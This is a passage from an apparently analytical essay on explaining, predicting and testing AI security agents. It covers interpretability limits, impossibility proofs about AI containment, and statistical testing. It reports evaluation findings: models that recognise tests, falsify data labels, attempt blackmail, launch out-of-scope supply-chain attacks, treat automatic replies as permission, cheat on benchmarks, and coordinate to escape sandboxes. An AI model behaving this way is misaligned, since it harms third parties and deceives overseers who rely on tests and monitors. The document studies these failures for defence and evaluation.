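One researcher keeps only h₁ and h₂, and the detector still gives the right answer for all four combinations of a and b. She concludes that it looks for a login in either copy and then rules out logins that appear in both. A colleague keeps only h₃ and h₄, also gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the detector checks separately for an erasure on each server. Their circuits, the parts of the network that suffice for the behaviour, share no units. Each researcher would wrongly expect the alerts to stop if she switched off her two units in the full detector.

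In 2025 Méloux and colleagues found this ambiguity systematically in small networks. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed causal tests on the same network. A defender who only wants predictions can ignore this ambiguity as long as the explanations agree on every input an intruder could send. It matters more to someone who wants to repair the detector, because changing two units may have no effect.

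One response is to look for the smallest circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this is. In one version of the problem, the researcher has a network M, one input x and a limit u, and wants a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x). A network with only 128 internal neurons has about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ groups of ten, which is too many to try one by one. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and for many versions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

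These proofs concern the worst case in simple networks without attention. Trained networks may be easier to analyze, just as companies plan good delivery routes every day even though finding the shortest one is also NP-hard. But Adolfi and colleagues think the trouble researchers have had in practice suggests otherwise.

They also show that more modest questions are tractable. One is to find a circuit that gives the right output but would fail if a particular neuron were removed. One can list the 128 neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed and presumably wrong with all removed, so repeatedly halving the range takes seven tests to find a point where removing one more neuron breaks the output. The remaining circuit may include many useless neurons, so it is a poor explanation. But it identifies a neuron whose removal changes what the circuit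 does, which may be enough for someone who wants to intervene. The tests cover only one input, and an intruder will use a different one.

### What interpretability can promise

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that by 2027 something like a brain scan for AI could reliably detect most problems in a model. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his warning that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

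Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued a month later that the programme was misguided. They compared large networks to brains and the weather, whose behaviour comes from so many interacting parts that no short description of them can capture it. They also thought that more than a decade of work had produced little of practical use, and cited DeepMind's move away from sparse dictionaries as evidence. They preferred to start with patterns spread across the whole network, and learn to read and control those without tracing individual neurons.

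Their comparison is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but the spider and Dallas experiments show that it is a weaker objection to explaining a particular decision. The Jacobian lens could support either side. It comes from a laboratory that does mechanistic interpretability, and its readings pass causal tests. But it reads patterns across the network, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and leaves the circuits unexplained.

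Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and is a co-author of both studies of dictionaries, wants less from the field than Amodei does. He has argued that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI but is worth having as one safeguard among several. Its value then depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. Suppose a monitor of the written reasoning misses 10% of an agent's misconduct and a probe misses 20%. If their failures are independent, only 2% escapes both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10% still escapes and the probe adds nothing. Misconduct that needs no deliberation may be hard for both to detect, since it leaves little in the chain of thought and perhaps little in the lens.

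For now, the more modest aim of partly explaining an agent's behavior seems right for security agents. A probe can be useful without explaining the whole agent, and a single causal test can correct a mistaken account of why the agent acted. Neither is good enough to justify giving an agent permissions that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding is lagging behind capability. In line with this warning, Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after its release, and the readings from the Opus 4.6 audit appeared five months after that model. But the lens needs only one matrix per layer, computed from a thousand texts, so a developer could apply it to its next model before release, although finding out what the readings mean takes longer.

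### When the cause lies outside the forward pass

Answering the spider question takes one forward pass. A security agent may write 200,000 tokens overnight, with a pass for each, and read files and tool results in between. If a probe wrongly reports deception at one token in 100,000, this run will produce two false reports on average. Nobody could read an attribution graph for every token, so an investigator first has to decide which tokens matter.

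Even a perfect graph of the right token may not show the original cause. Suppose the hospital's agent isolates the surgeons' server on Thursday because a note in its working files says that an intruder controls the server. The agent wrote the note on Monday, after another agent passed on a forged message that appeared to come from the IT staff. A graph of Thursday's command would correctly show how the agent used the note, but it would trace the command back no further than the note's words. To learn why the note existed, the investigator needs the file's history and Monday's transcript. To learn why the other agent believed the message, she needs that agent's activations, which she probably can't get if it runs on a different supplier's model.

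She can test the note the same way the head of security could test the calendar entry, by replaying the run with and without the note, starting from the files as they stood before Thursday's decision. If the agent isolates the server in 48 of 50 runs with the note and 5 of 50 without it, the note raises the isolation rate by 86 percentage points. The test requires a copy of the agent and a faithful copy of its surroundings, but not access to the weights. The surroundings are often harder to copy than the agent, because websites change and other agents may not repeat what they said.

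If removing the note has only a small effect, that doesn't rule it out as a cause. The same forged message may also be in a shared log, and either copy may be enough to make the agent act, as with the two signals in the OR detector. The investigator would have to remove both. In a run with thirty files she can't test every combination, but readings from inside the model can save her work. If the concept "forged" or "intruder" becomes active as the agent reads two of the thirty, she can test those two first.

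## Arguments that explanation and prediction are impossible in principle

An investigator with thirty suspicious files and too little time would do better with more computers or a better method. Some writers claim to prove that other limits would remain no matter how good the methods became. Their proofs rely on undisputed theorems about computation and logic, but the step from those theorems to an AI agent needs checking.

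### Decisions without an accurate explanation

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his claim that an advanced AI couldn't accurately explain some of its decisions on this argument:

1. A neural network's decision depends on its input and its whole model, which can mean billions of factors.
2. An explanation that reports every factor is just a copy of the model, and it makes nothing clearer.
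3. A useful explanation must be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so it is a form of lossless compression.
4. Some data can't be compressed without loss.
5. So some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and useful.

His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage application. He writes that an explanation naming the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

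Step 4 follows from counting. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give each N-bit string a shorter description of its own. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But this is a fact about all strings together, and it doesn't show that any particular agent's decisions are incompressible.

Step 3 also requires more than is needed to explain one decision. Suppose the network refuses everyone who has no income, whatever else the application contains. Then "she has no income" is a short explanation of a refusal, and it omits nothing that could have changed the outcome. Many real decisions may not be so simple, but finding out requires examining the network.

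Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He objects that these won't always be the best decisions, which may affect safety. This is a drawback of restricting the AI to explainable decisions, but it doesn't make such an AI impossible.

He also compares decisions to statements about whole numbers, and explanations to proofs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that includes basic arithmetic, leaves some true statement unproved. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions are fundamentally unexplainable, though he grants that the comparison may not preserve what the decisions mean. This is his weakest argument, because Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving the result of a calculation that finishes. The statement "given this input, the agent issued the command to isolate" always has a proof, which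 is the list of calculations that produced the command, though that list is far too long to read.

### How much a shorter explanation gets wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, develops the compression argument with more care. Let f be the function that gives an agent's action in each situation, and let an explanation be a simpler function g that imitates f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Rao's central theorem is that if

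K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain constant c, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one situation x. The proof takes two lines. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees one wrong answer and no more. How much that matters depends on how one measures error, and Rao defines two measures:

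average error = Σₓ p(x) d(f(x), g(x))

worst-case error = maxₓ d(f(x), g(x))

Here p(x) is how often situation x occurs. For yes-or-no answers, d is 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ. A detector with forty signals, each present or absent, has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. If all inputs are equally common and an explanation is wrong about one of them, its average error is about 10⁻¹² and its worst-case error is 1. The explanation is almost always right for routine alerts, but an intruder will look for the input it gets wrong.

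A simpler explanation can even have zero average error. Suppose the detector makes an exception for one strange input that never occurs in ordinary traffic. An explanation that leaves out this exception is simpler than the detector and right about every ordinary alert. A hospital that tested it on last year's alerts would find no errors. Rao's lemma that a simpler explanation always has some average error fails in this case.

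Rao also makes a much stronger claim about random functions, that for nearly all yes-or-no functions of n signals, an explanation errs on at least a quarter of the inputs unless it is almost as long as the full table of 2ⁿ answers. This is too strong, because an explanation that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. Rao's calculation holds for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. For twenty signals, that is roughly 189,000 bits, compared with about a million for the full table.

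Even the corrected result has little bearing on trained agents. A random function has no pattern, so nobody could train a network to predict its outputs on new inputs. An agent that handles new situations must have learned some regularities, and an explanation might describe them.

Rao's results about smooth functions, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, come closer to real models. To approximate such a function with error δ, one can divide the range of each of its d inputs into about L/δ parts and store one number for each of the resulting (L/δ)ᵈ or so cells. With ten parts per input, a file scanner with 135 inputs would need 10¹³⁵ cells. An explanation might have to be that long, but some smooth functions have much shorter ones. For example, a detector that always gives the same score is smooth, and a single number explains it perfectly. Rao states a lower bound for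 every smooth function, and this detector is a counterexample to it.

A single decision needs a much shorter explanation. Within a distance r of a given case, a smooth score differs from its value there by at most L × r, so if L × r is below δ, one number is enough for the whole neighbourhood. Rao claims that short explanations also exist for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof omits the space needed to store the different values. The explanation may not hold if an intruder's behaviour moves outside the neighbourhood.

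A more basic problem is that Rao uses the length of a program as a measure of how hard it is to understand. A program for perfect chess would fit on a page or two. It would follow every line of play to the end and choose the move that guarantees the best result. No computer could finish the search, but the program defines a policy that no human player could beat. The program is short, exact and easy to grasp, but it doesn't help a person work out the next move. Conversely, a long description, such as a telephone directory, can be trivial to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado as saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not the difficulty of understanding it.

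The chess program also weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. Rao assumes that unrestricted capability brings unlimited complexity, but a program can play perfect chess without it. The proof works at most for worst-case error, so a regulator who cared about average error might get all three for a particular agent. Rao applies the result to the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can interpret the output of high-risk systems, but interpreting an output doesn't require a function that could replace the system.

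### Explanations that are too hard for people

Yampolskiy also claims that an AI might give accurate explanations that nobody could understand. He argues that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. For example, a proof that giving up the queen forces checkmate in twelve moves would explain a chess program's decision to do so. But proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex, while human memory and intelligence are limited. He expects that nobody could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high, and thinks the real limit may be much lower. He compares a superintelligence to an adult who leaves out nearly everything when telling a five-year-old where babies come from.

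The checkmate example shows that a proof can be too long to read and still be useful. If the losing side has three possible replies at each turn, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. Hardly anyone would read them all, but a player can follow any line she doubts, and a simple program can check the rest.

Yampolskiy puts human short-term memory at about seven items, but people can write things down, and mathematicians understand long proofs by dividing them into parts. He also points out that simple abstract machines can't recognise some languages that more complex machines can. The simplest machines fail because their memory is fixed, whereas people can add to theirs.

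Yampolskiy claims that some ideas are beyond a person's ability to grasp, even with unlimited paper to work on. He doesn't prove this, but it is a plausible guess about very advanced systems. IQ scores can't show whether he is right, because they rank people against one another and don't measure how hard an idea is. The head of security may have only a minute to stop the agent, so time limits what they can understand well before intelligence does.

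The premise that an explanation is a proof of correctness also does not account for Rudin's distinction between explaining the world and explaining the model. A proof that the queen sacrifice wins shows why the move is good, but the program may have chosen it for some other reason.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy makes a separate claim about prediction. People can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

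1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

At most, this argument shows that nobody can predict all the decisions without help. Anyone who knows the rules can predict a chess champion's move when only one is legal. A weak player who runs an exact copy of a chess engine can predict all its moves without being any better at chess, so step 3 fails for people who have tools. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. He also notes that an agent need not be smarter than people to surprise them. It may search among options that people rarely consider, as some security agents now seem to do.

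Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the situation more exactly in 2008, in essays that Yampolskiy quotes, as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital, an online reference work, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who encountered the problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

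The builders of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which move it would make next. They could predict only that it would try to win. Suppose an observer guesses a chess engine's move correctly half the time. Her chance of guessing all forty moves of a game is about one in a trillion, yet she can be almost certain that the engine will beat an amateur. Both come from the engine's skill. If she could always find its next move on her own, she could play as well as it does and would have no reason to expect it to beat her.

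This kind of prediction requires knowing the agent's goal and how able it is to reach it. Deep Blue's builders knew its goal because they had programmed it. Nobody can determine a language model's goals by inspecting its weights, and the model may end up pursuing something other than the instructions in its prompt.

Knowing the outcome is also not enough for a hospital. If the staff tell a very capable agent to end an intrusion by morning, they can be fairly sure that it will, but it could do so by locking one account or by cutting off the wards. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable result, and that most of them are unsafe. In chess, by contrast, the rules exclude unacceptable moves, and only the result counts.

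Some things remain predictable however clever the agent is. Arbital's example is that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry very precisely. A computer with no network connection of any kind gives defenders similar confidence. Defenders can be much less confident where people know only some of the rules, as in human psychology, which is Arbital's example, and probably in a large office network full of undiscovered flaws. In such cases, an agent might win with a strategy that people wouldn't have recognised as winning even if they had seen it in advance.

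Predictions can also succeed at a coarser level. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids cannot be predicted exactly without running them, but their large-scale behaviour sometimes followed simpler rules that people could calculate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, though this would be hard with an opaque neural network.

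### A question that no program can always answer

No program can correctly determine, for every piece of software it reads, whether that software will ever contact an outside machine. Security staff would welcome even this limited answer, because they don't need to know every command an agent will issue.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. Somebody could then write a program Z that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, Z runs forever, and if H outputs no, Z stops. When Z is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is not correct in every case.

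Now suppose that a checker C always correctly answers whether a program will ever contact an outside machine. For any program T and input I, one can write a program Q with two steps:

1. Simulate T on input I, with no access to the network.
2. Send a message to an outside machine.

Q gets to step 2 only if T stops on I, so C's answer about Q would also show whether T stops. One could build such a Q for every T and I, so C would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, C can't exist.

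In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no checker can correctly decide whether every program has it. The theorem covers what programs compute, not features of their text, such as whether a program has more than a thousand lines, which a checker can determine by counting.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker whose only mistakes are rejections of harmless programs. Suppose programmers use a language in which only one instruction gives access to the network. A checker that rejects every program containing this instruction will never approve one that contacts an outside machine. It will also reject some harmless programs, such as a Q whose T never stops. Engineers who build systems so that others can check them accept such rejections.

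### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same proof with an act that harms people in place of the message. They define a superintelligent machine as one whose program R receives the state of the world D as input and acts on the result. Such a machine is containable if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Their argument has four steps:

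1. The control procedure needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly answers whether R will harm people when it receives D.
2. No function can do this for all programs and inputs, because it would solve the halting problem.
3. A superintelligence must be able to carry out any program, and the world may present it with any input.
4. So no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

"Containment" here means judging a program's future behaviour before it acts, rather than physically confining the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss placing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but object that people would lose its benefits. The theorem doesn't rule out the cage, because confining a machine doesn't require calculating what it will do. The title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent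 machines*, is therefore a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

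CSER also challenges step 3 by arguing that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

This reply is right about the theorem, but it applies less well to security agents than to most other software. To investigate an intrusion, the hospital's agent might download a script and run it, or start an unknown program to see what it does. Although the agent's own program is fixed, if it will run whatever it receives, no checker can correctly determine for every possible input whether it will contact an outside machine. An intruder can also choose some of the inputs. Step 3 may therefore hold for an ordinary agent with permission to run code. The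 hospital can still withdraw that permission, or let the agent run unknown code only on a machine without network access.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. They also observe that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees, and that nothing terrible has happened as a result. That record is less reassuring when an intruder is looking for the errors.

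The best evidence of practical difficulty in these arguments comes from tiny machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one with just five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, people still believed but couldn't prove that about 40 machines of this size would run forever. Mathematicians and amateurs working together online settled the remaining cases in 2024. The work took decades even though undecidability doesn't apply to any finite list of machines.

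### Finite machines and deadlines

The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but finite memory alone doesn't make it practical to determine whether a program halts. A closed machine with N possible states either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever, so one could find out which by running it for N steps. But even 300 bits of memory, enough for about 38 letters of text, have 2³⁰⁰, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. At a billion billion steps a second, the run could take 2 × 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

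A deadline makes prediction much easier. To find out whether the agent will contact an outside machine before six in the morning, an analyst can give a copy the same inputs and random numbers and run it until six. A single forward pass is even easier to predict because it takes a fixed number of operations. Undecidability therefore does not explain why language models are opaque.

Running a copy of the agent is useful as a warning only if the copy finishes before the original, and for some processes no method is much faster than running them. During an attack, the inputs also include the intruder's next moves, which the defenders don't know.

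### Which premises the proofs support

The general argument against controlling capable agents through explanation assumes that any account a person can grasp leaves out some of the agent's steps. Rao's theorem makes a stronger claim about accounts meant to replace the agent's whole policy. Such an account is wrong about at least one situation if its shortest program is much shorter than the agent's.

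The argument also requires that the omitted steps change what the agent does when much is at stake. No theorem shows this, since the one guaranteed error might concern a situation that never arises or doesn't matter. The evidence comes from experiments, such as those in which a planted clue changed a model's answer but its chain of thought never mentioned it. These experiments make it likely that some omissions will matter in security too, but they don't show how often.

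Rice's theorem partly supports the premise that people can't find the dangerous situations in time, because no method can find them for every possible agent. Whether a method exists for the hospital's agent depends on how its builders made it and what it is allowed to run. The proofs don't support the premise that control requires explanation, since the Faraday cage limits what an agent can do without anyone having to explain the agent.

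Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design. This would surprise few security engineers, since no firewall they have used was completely safe either. They would have to test the agent to find out how often it goes wrong and how hard it is for an intruder to make it go wrong.

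## Predicting an agent from tests

Happe and colleagues argue that the actions of AI agents in security are hard to explain, both before and after the agents take them. But a tester can measure how often an agent fails without explaining why. She can give the hospital's agent an alert, record whether it isolates the right machine, reset everything, and repeat the test enough times to estimate a failure rate.

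### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent fails with the same probability p in every run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in another. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can ask how large p could be before such luck becomes implausible. By convention, she draws the line where the luck would have a probability of 5%:

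(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, this 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. If the agent handles 30,000 alerts a year, the test can't rule out an annual total of about 90 failures, though the true number may be zero.

If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no failures. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) of at least one failure in the first 1,200 real alerts. To lower the upper limit to one failure a year, the tester needs about 90,000 clean runs. These would cost about $15 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range, though a run on a single alert should be far cheaper.

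The same uncertainty applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that would be more than enough for an attacker.

All these figures assume that the test conditions match those of real use and that the runs are independent. Agents can break both assumptions.

### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a valve, which behaves the same on a test bench as in a factory, an agent may behave differently when it is tested. It reads everything it is given, and an odd server name or an impossible task may lead it to infer that it is being tested.

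Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports the results in the model's system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. That result puts the upper limit on Astra's falsification rate with the explanation at 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without it.

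But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the "xhigh" reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6% at "max", Astra wrote in its chain of thought that this might be a test. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at "xhigh". Apollo has no figure for Sol because it couldn't read Sol's reasoning. Apollo concluded that, because Astra suspected a test so often and time was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

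Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows that an upper limit can be far too low when a model recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, which gives an upper limit of 1.7%, but it did so in 7.2% of runs after the researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. Their intervention may have changed other things. Still, a tester who relied on the 1.7% limit would have underestimated, by a factor of at least four, how often the model attempts blackmail when it believes the situation is real.

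Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, since an agent that believes nothing is real may see no reason to be careful. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate.

A better remedy is to build tests out of real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's programming tasks. To check the realism, it gave a judge model pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated transcript as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models produced much of that traffic, so the gap may reflect Astra more than the simulation.

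### How often GPT-6 Astra left its scope

AISI tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the real target uses (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, each with a difficult hacking challenge and a list of the networks in scope. In every scenario, earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident.

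Most runs began with a summary of work already done, like the ones long-running agents write when their text grows too long. Other models simulated the servers, websites and people, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, such as setting up a false identity, so AISI expects that longer runs would have produced higher rates.

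The instructions listed the permitted networks but did not say that everything else was forbidden. AISI then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" and reran the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. Astra attempted a delivery in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The hospital should put such a sentence in its agent's instructions, since it is easy to add. But the true rate in those ten scenarios could still be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the agent would still be able to attack.

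Astra also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A supervisor who leaves an agent's questions to an automatic reply may therefore grant permissions without knowing it.

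News reports and company documents give several other percentages for the same two models. They count different things:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all scenarios | trying to deliver malicious code outside the scope | 6% | 29% |
| AISI, ten most tempting scenarios | the same | – | 26 of 50 |
| The same ten, with the added sentence | the same | – | 4 of 49 |
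| AISI, earlier version | attacks on outside targets | – | 60 of 499 |
| Earlier version, internet more clearly excluded | the same | – | 2 of 500 |
| OpenAI, planted targets | a substantial attack on a planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, warnings | looking for a way round a barrier | 64% | 19% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's main results as 29.2% and 6.3%. The headline fits the 4 of 49 better than the 29.2%, which comes from runs without the added sentence. OpenAI's system card gives the figures from the earlier version of the simulation. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, so the rise from 12% to 29% doesn't show that Astra got worse.

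Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's ordinary cyber tests. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating if it serves the task's goal, so the term covers much milder conduct than planting malicious code.

The sharpest conflict is between AISI's 29% and OpenAI's 0%. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier way to the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which the agent was not allowed to attack. Astra never attacked it, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what appears to be the same test, perhaps averaged over several levels of reasoning effort.

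Both results can be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI planted two services inside a test network, while AISI's targets were projects on a simulated internet, and most of AISI's runs began with a long record of failure. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's own test with warnings supports this, since the model that never touched the planted targets looked for a way round a barrier in 19% of runs. A failure rate describes an agent in a particular kind of situation, so the hospital can't apply either figure to its own network.

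AISI's figure may also be too high, because Astra often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues found that some of these suspicions were correct and others mistaken. For example, Astra declared a file's fingerprint fake because it counted 63 characters when there were 64. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, so its belief in a simulation may have been as much an excuse for attacking as a cause. In either case, a hospital wouldn't want an agent that attacks after making such mistakes.

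### When one run affects another

Runs can depend on one another even if the agents never meet. AISI ran each scenario five times, and an agent that attacks in one run of a tempting scenario is more likely to attack in the next. If n runs consist of groups of m runs that share a scenario, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With ρ = 0.5, 500 runs in groups of five are worth about 167. If none of them had failed, the upper limit would be 1.8% rather than 0.6%.

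Contact between agents causes a larger error in the prediction. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they work independently, about one will succeed on average, and the chance that five or more do is below 1%. If they can exchange messages, there is still a 70% chance that at least one finds the way out, but that agent can then tell the other 1,199 how to do it. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart joined the attack on Hugging Face. No one could have predicted a number like that from tests of one agent at a time.

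OpenAI has since started to measure contact between agents. In a sample of Sol's runs on the test with planted targets, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of reaching them. For Astra the share was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents tries is about 91%.

An attempt at contact matters only if another agent responds to it. OpenAI therefore gave both models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board, where messages urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. Astra's result is encouraging, but a useful tip from an agent stuck on the same problem may be harder to resist than a stranger's request for private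 data. OpenAI also notes that none of these measurements cover contact between agents working for the same user in the same copy of its programming tool, although it had noticed such contact in internal testing.

### How scoring changes a model's measured ability

Forecasts of what agents will be able to do depend on tests too, and cheating can distort them badly. Many forecasters rely on the time horizons that METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

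share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, either by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. Scored this way, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval was so wide because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

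A small change in scoring can have such a large effect because the fitted curve extends beyond the longest tasks tested. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks, so its horizon is ten hours. If cheating raises its success rate on the ten-hour tasks to 80%, the curve flattens and reaches 50% only at about 510 hours, far longer than any task the model was tested on.

The right score depends on what one wants to know. An employer who needs honest work should count a cheat as a failure. Someone who has to contain the agent should worry about the higher score, because finding a fault in a test environment takes much the same skill as finding one in a sandbox. But a successful cheat doesn't show that the model could have done 270 hours of ordinary work.

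METR's measurements are noisy even without this problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a news report that horizons in this update double roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate is right, 11.3 and 270 hours are about four and a half doublings apart, and the choice of how to score cheating moves a forecast by about sixteen months.

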